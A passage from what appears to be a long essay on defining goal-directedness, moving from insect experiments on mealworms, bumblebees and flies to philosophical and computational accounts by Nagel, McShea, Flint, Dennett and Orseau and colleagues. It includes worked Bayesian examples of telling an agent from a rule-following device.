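Dissegna and colleagues reply that the two arms looked the same and that the apple appeared only when a larva reached the end, so nothing in the arm could become attractive. But the larvae could somehow tell left from right, and if they used a lamp or a smell in the room to recognise the correct arm, the Pavlovian explanation is still possible. Goodman describes how Tolman's laboratory dealt with this problem in rats by starting them from opposite sides of a cross-shaped maze. When started from the opposite side,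 a rat that has learned to turn right goes to a different place, while a rat that has learned the place has to turn left to reach it.

They also argue that their result would be even more remarkable if it were Pavlovian, because it would show that automatic responses are under goal-directed control. That doesn't follow, because approaching an attractive place could depend on the value of food and still fail the instrumental criterion. A better test would have larvae perform two different actions at the same spot for two different foods, and then devalue one food. If the larvae gave up only the action that earned that food, attraction to the spot couldn't explain it.

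A recent criticism of devaluation tests is that they can also lead to the opposite mistake, in which goal-directed behaviour is classed as habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to press keys for money, then made one of the rewards cost them money instead. Students who seemed to be acting out of habit were often those who had misunderstood the change or for whom the devaluation had not worked well. A reanalysis of two earlier studies, in which people ate one food until they were full, gave a similar result. Some apparently habitual people may still have wanted the food.

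This doesn't weaken the mealworm result, because the mealworms did stop. But if a bee went on working for sugar after an experimenter had tried to put her off it, we would need to check that that bee no longer liked sugar before calling her behaviour a habit.

### Bumblebees that use a ball as a step

Another way to look for a goal is to give an animal a problem that its usual behaviour can't solve. In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published such an experiment in *Science*. *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes the round arena they used, which was 3.2 centimetres high, so a bumblebee could walk but not fly. An artificial blue flower was on the ceiling, just out of reach. To get to it, a bee had to roll a foam ball underneath and climb on top.

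About 75 per cent of the fully prepared bees succeeded. Bees that knew the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees that knew neither. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees can solve problems on the fly* describes a few bees that ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to try to drink. The researchers counted these attempts as failures, but they show that a bee could try to reach the flower in more than one way.

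The bees had moved the ball for sugar before the test, although many reports called them untrained. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore saying that nobody had trained them to roll the ball. But the team's own description of the experiment, Bhambore and colleagues (2026), *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, lists preparation in which bees had to push the ball off the flower to reach the sugar. They had therefore learned that moving the ball could get them sugar, but not that they should bring it to the flower.

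Loukola himself raised the possibility that the bees were just playing. In WXXI News' *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), he notes that bumblebees love rolling balls and might solve the first task by chance. The later experiments hid the flower to test this:

- One barrier: the bee couldn't see the flower from where the ball started and had to push the ball through an opening. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 16 of 22 bees succeeded.
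- Several barriers: the bee had to move the ball through a series of compartments, while control bees had the same layout with no flower.
- Two hidden compartments: the bee had seen which one held the flower, but couldn't see it from the ball. Refractor reports that 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball into the correct one, and 16 of them did so without first trying the wrong side.

If bees chose between the two compartments at random, at least 23 of 30 would be correct only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so chance and simple attraction to a visible flower are poor explanations. The researchers recorded bees leaving the ball to look into the compartments before moving it, so some may have had to remember the location only briefly. Even so, something in the bee had to store the location while she moved the ball.

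It is less clear that the bees understood what the ball was for. A bee that remembered where the flower was, headed for it, and tended to roll along any ball she had learned to handle would often bring the ball under the flower. She might then climb on it simply because it was in the way. A target signal like the fly's, combined with a tendency to roll balls, could produce much of the result. The control bees without a flower don't rule this out, since they had no target to head for.

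Researchers could test this by lowering the ceiling until a bee can reach the flower from the floor. A bee that uses the ball as a step should leave it behind, whereas a bee that takes balls wherever she is going should still bring it. Researchers could also test bees that are familiar with the ball but have never earned sugar by moving it. Loukola says the preparation was needed partly to stop bees being afraid of a new object, and this group would show whether losing that fear is enough.

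The experiment also doesn't test how much the bees valued the sugar. An experimenter could make the sugar unpleasant somewhere else, then see whether the bees still used the ball. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence that bees represent where a flower is than that they are goal-directed in the narrow sense.

### Evidence about insect consciousness

Loukola said that the bees needed "to have a goal in mind", but he and his colleagues don't claim that the bees are conscious. Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London and took no part in the experiment, told Prisco that humans are surrounded by other thinking beings, however differently they think. In *The Mind of a Bee* (2022), Chittka argued that bees may well have some form of consciousness. Members of his group reported in the same year that bumblebees repeatedly roll balls for no reward, and suggested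 that they might enjoy it.

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein offered an argument that involves the brain region containing the fly's compass:

1. The vertebrate midbrain combines information about where an animal is, what surrounds it and what it needs.
2. A unified model of this kind is enough for a basic form of conscious experience.
3. Insect brains build a similar model.
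4. Therefore insects have a basic form of conscious experience.

The fly experiments support part of the third premise, because they show an insect brain combining the animal's heading with a target. They don't support the second premise. Someone who thinks experience requires a cerebral cortex, or a particular kind of feedback between brain areas, can accept all the fly results and still reject the conclusion.

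A target signal alone is much less than the unified model Barron and Klein describe. The robot Toto had a circuit that stood for its destination, and Mitchell and Webb's smallest circuit has a target signal with only twelve neurons, which a computer can simulate. If such a signal were enough for awareness of a goal, the small program simulating that circuit would be aware of where it was going. An insect could also be conscious without a target signal, for instance if it felt pain while sitting still.

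Devaluation doesn't settle whether an animal is aware of its goal either. Dissegna and colleagues write that their results reveal a complex and rich mind, but a program could store a value for apple, lower it after tasting lemon, and choose the other arm. Researchers can compare what people do with what they report about their goals, but insects can't report anything, so the evidence has to be indirect. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* reports that Bhambore's team plans to monitor bees' bodies while they solve problems, looking for signs of something like a human "aha" moment. A sudden change at the moment of solution would help to show when a bee worked out what to do, though not whether she felt anything.

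## Defining a goal by behaviour alone

Several philosophers and engineers have argued that pursuing a goal is a pattern of behaviour, so an agent can pursue one without representing it, let alone being aware of it. Researchers had to record from a fly's brain to find its goal neurons, but on this view an observer needs no evidence from the brain to identify a goal. For example, anybody watching a falcon chase a mouse will say that the falcon is trying to catch it.

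### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known early statement of the idea that a goal can be defined by behaviour alone. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to wartime work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a target.

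They counted any outwardly detectable change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, as behaviour. They then narrowed this down in four steps:

1. Active: the thing supplies the energy for what it does, unlike a thrown stone.
2. Purposeful: an observer can interpret the behaviour as directed toward a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to another object or event.
3. Teleological: signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on, which is negative feedback.
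4. Predictive: the thing heads for where its goal will be. A cat does this when it chases a mouse, but an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

A clock fails at the second step, because its hands move in an orderly way but not toward any final condition. A homing torpedo passes the first three. Feedback also answers an old worry that a goal, which lies in the future, would have to cause what happens now. What turns the torpedo is an error that already exists, the difference between where it is heading and where the ship is. (Mayr later answered the same worry with an evolved program.)

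Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, get a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot even further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to what happens in people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a person lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

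Awareness has a small part in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of purpose. They thought that people get the concept from being aware of their own voluntary actions. A person chooses to drink, for example, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. An observer can still apply the concept to a torpedo, which is aware of nothing.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a snake's strike as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct it. The blue-shooting robot's shot is the same kind of behaviour, because nothing can change it after the laser fires. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. That stretches the term, because a signal that only starts a movement doesn't correct an error.

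### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Feedback is a mechanism, and later writers tried to describe the pattern of behaviour it produces. In 1950 the philosopher Gerd Sommerhoff proposed what he called directive correlation. When a falcon dives at a mouse that may bolt left or right, both animals' paths depend on which way the mouse bolts. The paths are directively correlated if, for a range of possible bolts, the falcon's path would match the mouse's closely enough to end in a capture. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that this definition is about what would happen in various circumstances, including ones that never arise.

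Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work. He required plasticity and persistence. Plasticity can involve reaching the goal by different causal paths as well as from different starting points, and persistence only has to hold for disturbances within a certain range. He added a third condition, independence, which means that, within limits, each variable governing the system could have any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others.

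His main example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After a long drink, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less, and after heavy sweating the reverse happens.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates the independence condition with Nagel's example of the Watt governor. As a steam engine speeds up, the governor's two arms spread and reduce the engine's supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed. The link between speed and angle therefore comes from how the machine is assembled, not from the laws of nature alone. Nagel hoped that this condition would exclude cases of mere physics.

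None of the three conditions requires a designer, so a machine that came together by accident could meet them. Tugby recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people, although its designer intended something else.

### Fields and basins

Nagel's conditions don't explain what makes a system persistent and plastic. In *Teleology*, McShea attributes this to a surrounding field, such as the sound that guides a torpedo. He adds that the moving thing needs some freedom to stray, because it can't recover from errors if it never makes any. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) give the example of someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark. The shape of the wall is the field, and it is still there when the hand goes the wrong way.

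They also turned persistence and plasticity into measurements. If a thing makes *N* moves, *G* of them toward the goal, and a randomly moving thing would go toward the goal in a proportion *R* of its moves, then:

persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

A thing that always moves toward its goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is how much further a thing travels for each extra unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. If starting a millimetre further away adds 4 millimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

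Lee and McShea applied the first measure to *E. coli* in a gradient of attractant, using positions recorded every half second. Over most of the gradient its persistence was only about 0.04, which, with *R* at 0.5, means about 52 per cent of its moves were toward the attractant. Lee and McShea think goal-directedness comes in degrees, and they don't propose a minimum score for having a goal.

Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, proposed a similar definition that covers computer programs as well as living things. An optimising system is one that tends to move from any state in a large set, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, works out the slope of (*x*² − 2)², and moves *x* downhill by a fraction of that slope. If the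 fraction is a tenth and the first guess is 1, the next guesses are 1.4, 1.422 and 1.409, approaching 1.4142. If somebody resets the guess to 1 halfway through, the program repeats those steps and reaches the same answer. If the first guess is 10, the numbers grow without limit, so 10 is outside the basin.

A bottle cap isn't part of an optimising system in this sense, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that has spilled. A growing tree is an optimising system, because it keeps growing toward full size after somebody cuts off a branch. Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimising and which part is optimised.

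### Five cases

A system can pass for one end and fail for another, so each row below names the end.

| System and end | Does feedback correct it? | Is it persistent and plastic? | Is it an optimising system? | What authors could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: 20 °C at the sensor | Yes | Yes, while the heater can keep up | Yes | What the goal belongs to |
| Blue-shooting robot: no blue objects | Not during a shot | Only if blue things are in its path and lasers destroy them | Weakly | Whether a shot without feedback has a purpose |
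| *E. coli*: more attractant | Yes, over a few seconds | Yes, but only slightly | Yes, on average | Whether its goal is the attractant or food |
| Righting shoot: nearly vertical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether any part of it pursues the goal |
| Digger wasp: cricket in the nest | Yes | Yes, if the experimenter stops moving the cricket | Yes, if she keeps searching | How much disturbance a goal must survive |

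The thermostat passes every test, but it isn't clear what has the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues would attribute the goal to the device. Lee and McShea describe the temperature of the house as goal-directed, with the heating system directing it. Flint would treat the device, the air and the walls as a single system.

Whether the robot counts as goal-directed depends on which disturbances we allow. It can cope with somebody moving a blue box to another spot in front of it, but not with a hologram or an inverting lens. Nagel's persistence applies only "within a certain range", and his definition doesn't specify how wide that range should be. McShea would also have trouble finding a field that guides the robot, because it moves forward by a fixed distance whatever it sees.

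Fabre's most stubborn wasp went down alone forty times, but by these definitions that doesn't count against her having a goal. She would presumably have stocked her nest if he had left the cricket alone after the fortieth move. She failed because he moved it every time she went inside, just as a thermostat would fail if somebody let in cold air whenever the heater began to warm the room.

### A marble in a bowl

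McFarland's marble, which always settles at the bottom of its bowl, seems to be both plastic and persistent. The resemblance to a thermostat can be exact. Suppose that the bowl is full of thick syrup and that *x* is the marble's distance from the bottom. In a suitably shaped bowl, the marble moves according to:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*

Now let *x* be the difference between a well-insulated room's temperature and 20 °C, and suppose a heater and a cooler work in proportion to that difference. The same equation describes the room. If *k* is 0.1 per minute, both the marble's distance and the room's temperature difference halve about every seven minutes. The two paths are identical, so no rule about the shape of the path can include the room and exclude the marble. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* makes the related point that negative feedback doesn't distinguish the Watt governor from simpler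 systems.

Nagel's independence condition is supposed to solve this problem, but it isn't clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six versions and rejects them all.

| Version of the condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | This is true of a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore it | Gravity and magnetism both restore a steel pendulum above a magnet |
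| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles respond separately to the blood, so this excludes Nagel's own example |
| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | They balance in any goal-directed system that is working properly |
| They are independent except where the system itself makes them balance | A marble also loses this balance if somebody smashes the bowl |
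| The link between disturbance and correction isn't simple | Traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge could control the temperature of the rubber band, and the result would still be a pendulum |

Rosenblueth and colleagues can rule out the marble more simply, since they allow only active behaviour to have a purpose and the marble supplies no energy of its own. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air. By this rule, a vulture soaring down to a carcass would have no purpose while it soars.

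Flint accepts the marble as a weak optimising system. The marble recovers from changes in its position or speed, but a barrier on the slope will stop it, whereas a capable robot tasked with getting the marble to the bottom would lift it over. This test distinguishes a marble well from a woodpecker looking for grubs, but less well from a simple heater. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a new target, as turning a dial does for a thermostat. But a tree does badly on that test too, since changing its target would mean altering the DNA in all its cells.

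Measuring the degree of goal-directedness doesn't help either. On Lee and McShea's measures, a marble sinking straight to the bottom through syrup would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, while *E. coli* scores 0.04 for persistence. Lee and McShea avoid this result by using their measures only on systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its movement has no value. If an animal kept its balance using a similar object in a bowl-like organ, the object would move exactly as the marble does, but its movement would be good for the animal, and it would be part of a goal-directed system. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) add a similar requirement, that the behaviour can be correct or mistaken. Blood acts correctly when it clots in a wound and makes a mistake when it clots and blocks a healthy artery,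 but a marble that gets stuck on a crumb has not made a mistake.

These proposals exclude the ordinary marble, but only because they depend on what is good for an organism, not just on its pattern of behaviour. That criterion also needs some qualification, because mutant bacteria that can't use galactose get no benefit from swimming toward it. So the objection succeeds against a definition by behaviour alone, unless defenders of that definition accept that marbles have goals.

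Nagel worried about how much this classification depends on the observer. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's reminder that before Newton, people thought falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. Those people would not have found it odd to say that a marble has a goal.

### Goals that don't exist

If signals from the goal have to steer behaviour, the goal has to exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which can have sent them any signals.

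Fruit flies raise this problem because they headed back toward a trail of vinegar scent after a computer had removed the trail. Without a gradient, *E. coli* swims at random and isn't heading for anything, so the problem doesn't arise.

The best reply is to replace actual signals with possible ones. The fly would have reached the trail if it had still been there, and experimenters can check this by leaving the trail in place in other runs. Likewise, a knight would have taken the Grail home if it had been in a chapel he searched. This reply works well for goals that are merely absent.

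Defining a goal by behaviour alone works badly for goals that can't be reached. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. We can't usefully ask what he would have done if the construction had existed. Lee and McShea credit the philosopher Douglas Ehring with raising this difficulty for Nagel, whose conditions require a system to be capable of reaching its goal. Hobbes wanted a correct drawing, so it doesn't help to reply that he was aiming at one that convinced him.

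McShea could answer that the field in such cases is inside the person. In *Teleology* he speculates that a want is a large-scale structure in the brain that surrounds and directs a person's thoughts. Someone who wants to post a letter stops to pick up the newspaper, answers the phone, drives round some roadworks and still gets to the post office. A want of this kind could direct Hobbes without any signal from a squared circle. But this answer no longer defines a goal by behaviour alone, because it relies on something inside the agent that directs the behaviour.

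### One pattern, many goals

Scheffler's other example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat might be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching fits other goals equally well. Tugby follows the attempts to identify the goal by asking what the cat would do:

1. The cat is waiting for a mouse if it would catch one that appeared. But suppose that its owner would offer it some salmon at that very moment, and it would forget the mouse. It was still waiting for a mouse until then.
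2. We could require the cat's relevant inner properties to stay the same for long enough. But something outside the cat, such as confusing shadows, might still make it miss.
3. We could add "if there are no obstacles". But if an obstacle is anything that prevents the capture, this says only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't.

Defining a goal by behaviour alone can also attribute a goal to an animal that doesn't have it. A crouching cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it isn't crouching to get cream.

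Considering what would make the cat leave may help identify its goal. If it saw the mouse escape through another hole, it would probably go after it, but it would stay if somebody put away the cream in the kitchen. This test favours the mouse over the cream and still uses only behaviour. Wright's plankton, which follow a lamp, show that such tests can also separate two ends that normally occur together.

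More testing therefore answers much of the objection, but it also makes every regular error count as a goal. Ehring imagined a bird of prey that is trying to kill but systematically misses and only wounds its victims. However many tests we run, wounding is the outcome that the bird reaches from many starting points and despite disturbance. The same problem arises with Lee and McShea's data, in which *E. coli* followed an attractant that it can't digest. Judged by behaviour alone, the cell successfully pursued the attractant. We would need to know what its receptors evolved to do before we could say that it was looking for food and had made a mistake.

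Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, as some philosophers treat fragility. On this view, a glass's fragility explains why it would break if dropped, and isn't just another name for that fact. A bird could then have the goal of killing even if it never killed anything. This allows for error, but it doesn't give an observer a way to discover which goal the bird has.

### People who give up

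Okasha objects that human behaviour often lacks the pattern. People pursue something briefly and then do something else, and when one method fails they may try another, change their goal or give up. He thinks we count their behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of a goal, not because it resembles the control of body temperature.

One reply is that persistence comes in degrees. Lee and McShea describe somebody who rarely thinks about her goal and mostly makes small, random movements, but makes great progress whenever she concentrates. Her persistence is low and her plasticity is high, but she still has a goal.

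In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer a better definition, which requires an agent to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it in a meaningful way. Success counts as a meaningful ending, and so does "coherent abandonment", so a person who gives up on a locked door may still have been trying to open it.

This answers the objection that goals require endless persistence, but it makes the definition depend on why somebody stopped. Suppose a woman looks for her keys for ten minutes and then leaves the house. She may have decided that catching her bus mattered more, or a phone call may have made her forget the keys. Her search might look the same in both cases, but only the first is clearly a coherent abandonment. Five of Brockmann's wasps gave up searching for prey that kept disappearing. They may have responded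 sensibly to a hopeless situation, or their tendency to search may have run down, and we can't tell which from the fact that they left.

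## Defining a goal by inner representation or by the observer's explanation

Whether someone has abandoned a search for keys or forgotten about it depends on the searcher's mental state. Okasha thinks philosophers should stop trying to define goals by behaviour and look at its causes instead. He suggests that a system pursues a goal when an inner state representing that goal helps to produce the system's behaviour. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with its actual condition and acts to reduce the difference.

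This definition avoids several problems with behavioural ones. A salmon can represent a stream that has dried up, and Hobbes could represent a square with the same area as his circle, so both can have goals they cannot reach. A marble represents nothing, so it has no goal, however reliably it reaches the bottom of the bowl. The representation needn't be conscious, so a fruit fly's goal neurons qualify. Dickinson's definition is narrower because it also requires the animal to know how its action affects the outcome. Okasha thinks this is too strict, since an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action earns which reward.

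### Dials, thresholds and genes

It is less clear which inner states represent a goal. A thermostat's setting stays the same while the room warms and cools, and changing the setting changes the temperature at which the room settles. The fly's target signal has the same two properties, so it is hard to say that the signal represents a goal and the setting does not.

A threshold is often just a trigger. The blue-shooting robot fires when the average for blue passes 150, but it doesn't then act to lower the average to 150. A simple thermostat might also have one threshold and run its heater whenever the reading is below 20. That threshold is also a target, because the heater keeps running until the reading reaches 20. A stored number therefore represents a goal only if the system keeps measuring the same quantity and correcting it.

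Genes are harder to classify. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that our core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes produced by inner states sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha's definition doesn't require that resemblance, but under it the tadpole's development is goal-directed only if the tadpole somehow represents the frog. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent the bodies they help to build, though this is more controversial than the idea that brains represent things. A tadpole's genes may instead guide its development without representing the frog, as a recipe can list the steps without describing the finished dish.

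### Goals that combine with other goals

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, David Abel and Mark Ho write that psychologists and computer scientists usually expect a goal representation to combine with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will lengthen the practice runs gradually. If the runner then learns that stretching helps to prevent injuries, they will start stretching. Abel and Ho don't offer these as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

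Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Suppose a rat has two routes to a big cheese, one passing a small cheese on the left and the other passing a small cheese on the right. If it averaged the two routes, it would walk up the middle and miss both small cheeses. If it combined the two goals, it would collect all three.

By this standard, a thermostat's dial represents a goal poorly, because the thermostat cannot use the information that a window is open. Wei Dai's grid robot does better, since a corrected model would lead it to shoot the projector instead of the hologram. Mealworms may also combine a goal with new knowledge, if they stopped turning toward the apple because they had learned to dislike it. The fly is harder to place because, although experience with a smell can change its target direction, none of the fly experiments gave a fly two targets to combine.

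Different representations can also lead to the same behaviour. Someone who wants to eat out less and someone who wants to cook at home more will spend their evenings in much the same way, although it is easier to plan around a dish than around all the restaurants to avoid. An observer who only wants to predict where they will have dinner does not need to know which goal each person has.

### The intentional stance

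Dennett based his account of goals on prediction. In the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict from what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring because somebody designed it to. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. According to Okasha, Dennett thought we should ask whether it helps to treat behaviour as coming from beliefs and desires, and that it was a mistake to ask whether the behaviour really comes from them.

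*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For a computer that plays a board game, the intentional stance is much more useful. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

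The intentional stance can also suggest experiments. When a predator approaches a piping plover's young, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. If the bird wants the predator to follow, it should adjust the display to what the predator does. Carolyn Ristau found that the display was highly sensitive to the predator's position and movement.

The table compares Okasha's definition with Dennett's approach, using the same ends as before and adding the fly.

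| System and end | Does an inner state represent the end? | Does "it wants this" predict as well as the known rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: 20 °C at the sensor | Yes, the setting | Yes |
| Blue-shooting robot: no blue objects | No | Only until it meets a hologram or a lens |
| *E. coli*: more attractant | No | Roughly, but it doesn't predict when the cell tumbles |
| Righting shoot: nearly vertical | No | Roughly, but it doesn't predict how far the shoot overshoots |
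| Digger wasp: cricket in the nest | Nobody knows | Not for wasps that repeat every visit |
| Fruit fly: its chosen direction | Yes | Yes, when it corrects its course |

These answers depend partly on what the observer knows. Somebody who has read the robot's five-step program has no reason to take the intentional stance, but somebody who has only watched the robot in ordinary rooms has one. It would be strange if the robot lost a goal because someone read its code. Dennett can reply that reading the code changes only our need for the stance, and that the pattern in the robot's behaviour existed before anyone read it. But the robot's behaviour doesn't fit this pattern in the hologram room, so even an observer who can't read code should eventually stop thinking that the robot wants to remove blue.

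### Do people project goals onto nature?

Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people see goals in nature because of how human minds work. Biologists routinely talk about functions, but most rarely call anything "goal-directed". The processes that philosophers put in this class also work very differently from one another, so knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's development and an immune system making new cells may have nothing in common except that each reminds us of somebody trying to do something.

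This would explain why the class is so mixed, but some of its members could still have goals. Okasha argues that if inner representations cause much of human behaviour, we have every reason to allow that they cause some animal behaviour too, because humans and other animals share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. So he thinks we project goals onto *Portia* spiders, if they do follow the rule of thumb about horizontal lines, but not onto every animal.

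McFarland extends the charge to human behaviour, arguing that people only believe they have goals. Okasha thinks McFarland could not see how to fit everyday talk about beliefs and desires with neuroscience, and compares this with the philosopher Paul Churchland's argument that such talk is mistaken. The fly experiments are a partial answer, because they show in some detail how neurons can store a target direction that guides steering. But a stored direction is much less than a desire, so McFarland could have accepted these results. He has more trouble explaining what our mistake is, because if natural selection has programmed us to believe falsely that we have goals, we have at least one belief, and a belief seems to be a mental representation.

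In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) instead has the observer decide where the agent ends. In goal-directed behaviour, many starting states lead to a few final ones. The laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state can't disappear and must go somewhere outside whatever we call the agent. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens a door between two chambers only for gas molecules moving left. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever each molecule started. If we leave the demon out of the system, the gas behaves as if it "wants" to shrink. If we include the demon and its memory, which still records where the molecules came from, no information has disappeared and there is no goal.

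By this measure, a marble sinking through a bowl of syrup also has a goal, because information about its starting point ends up in the motion of the syrup. Samengo allows for such cases by adding that people attribute goals only when the real source of the order is hidden or too complicated to track. The shape of the bowl easily explains where the marble ends up, so nobody needs to say that the marble wants to reach the bottom. The observer can choose whether to include the demon, but once that choice is made, it is a matter of fact whether many starting states lead to a few final ones.

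### Agents the size of a cell

In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), the biologist Michael Levin and Dennett wanted biologists to attribute more goals. They complained that biologists describe cells as detecting chemicals and attacking intruders, but deny that this commits them to talk of purposes. They proposed that every organism, down to a single cell, is an agent with an agenda. SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that they were careful not to claim that such simple systems are conscious.

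In their scheme, agents differ in the scale of their goals. Mind Matters (2020) quotes them saying that a single cell has little memory or anticipation and that its goals are "roughly the size of one cell", while tissues, brains and swarms can represent and pursue bigger goals. This fits *E. coli* well, since the only set value in its chemotaxis pathway is for the activity of an enzyme inside the cell.

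An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a cell still has to predict its behaviour well, and can easily choose the wrong goal. If we assume that *E. coli* wants nourishment, we will wrongly predict that mutants unable to digest galactose won't swim towards it. We can correct the prediction by assuming that the bacterium wants whatever binds to its receptors, but then we have inferred the goal from the mechanism. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to its problems. That would at least give researchers something to test, although a system can search efficiently without representing what it is searching for.

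### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a "device", a rule connects its inputs to its outputs. If it is an "agent", it has a goal and usually chooses the action that serves the goal best. Each hypothesis gives the observed behaviour some probability, and if the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives:

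P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled the triangle as a device that responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The device has four possible moves in each of 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 300 trillion, possible rules. They also modelled the triangle as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

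| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach by following a simple rule.

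The results depend on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. "Device" was the better explanation when the agent hypothesis allowed only one goal, but "agent" was much better when the hypothesis allowed the goal to change. A triangle whose goal was to run in circles would have counted as a device, because that goal wasn't on the list.

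### Three shots at a hologram

The same method works for the blue-shooting robot. Suppose that a script would fire at the hologram on 99 per cent of visits, allowing for an occasional fault, and a true minimiser of blue would do so on 10 per cent. If the robot fires on three visits out of three, the odds in favour of the script are:

(0.99 / 0.1)³ = 9.9³ ≈ 970 to 1

An observer who started with no preference should now give the minimiser a probability of about 0.1 per cent. An observer who had seen the robot clear many rooms and started out favouring the minimiser by 100 to 1 should now favour the script by about 10 to 1.

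However, this calculation assumes that a minimiser of blue would know how holograms work. Wei Dai's grid robot always expects its shot to remove the blue, so it would also fire on about 99 per cent of visits. Further shots would not help an observer distinguish it from the script. Suppose the observer starts with probabilities of 50 per cent for a script, 45 per cent for a well-informed minimiser and 5 per cent for one with a false belief about holograms. After three shots, these become about 90.8, 0.1 and 9.1 per cent. The observer can almost rule out the well-informed minimiser, but the script is still ten times as likely as the mistaken one.

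Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows for an agent whose model of the world is wrong but improves with experience. Such an agent is easier to distinguish from a script. If it fired with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1 on successive visits as it learned about holograms, shots on all three visits would be about 20 times more likely from the script than from the agent. But this test could not distinguish a script from a minimiser that never learns. Somebody would have to look inside the minimiser, or correct its belief and see what it did next.

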